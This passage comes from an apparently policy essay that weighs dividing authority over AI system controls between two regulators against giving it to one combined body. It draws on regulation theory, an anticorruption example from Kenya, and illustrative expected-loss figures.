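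Other models suggest that dividing authority reduces efficiency. In *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, Martimort (1999) argues that governments have several regulators because their ability to keep commitments is limited. Two regulators leave the firm less profit from its private information than one would, but the outcome is less efficient. A government facing a large developer may accept that tradeoff. In June 2026 American officials demanded a guarantee from Anthropic and then settled for less. A second body with a say in lifting the controls would have made that retreat harder, whether or not it was wise.

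### A cost outside the arithmetic

The model assumes that the chance of persuading an official stays the same however many others share the decision, but shared responsibility may raise it. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Should Anticorruption Agencies Have the Power to Prosecute?* (2015) describes how, when one agency investigates corruption and another prosecutes it, investigators say prosecutors refuse solid cases, prosecutors say the cases are weak, and the public cannot tell who is at fault. In Kenya the heads of the two agencies often argued in public, which soured relations between their staff.

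In design C, either body could blame the other for leaving a system on, and an official who expects to escape blame has less reason to resist a company's lawyers. If this raised a company's chance of persuading each body from 20 to 40 per cent, C's loss would rise to about 1.38 per system. A combined body that companies could still persuade only 20 per cent of the time would have a lower loss, 1.16, despite its poorer evidence and its defensiveness.
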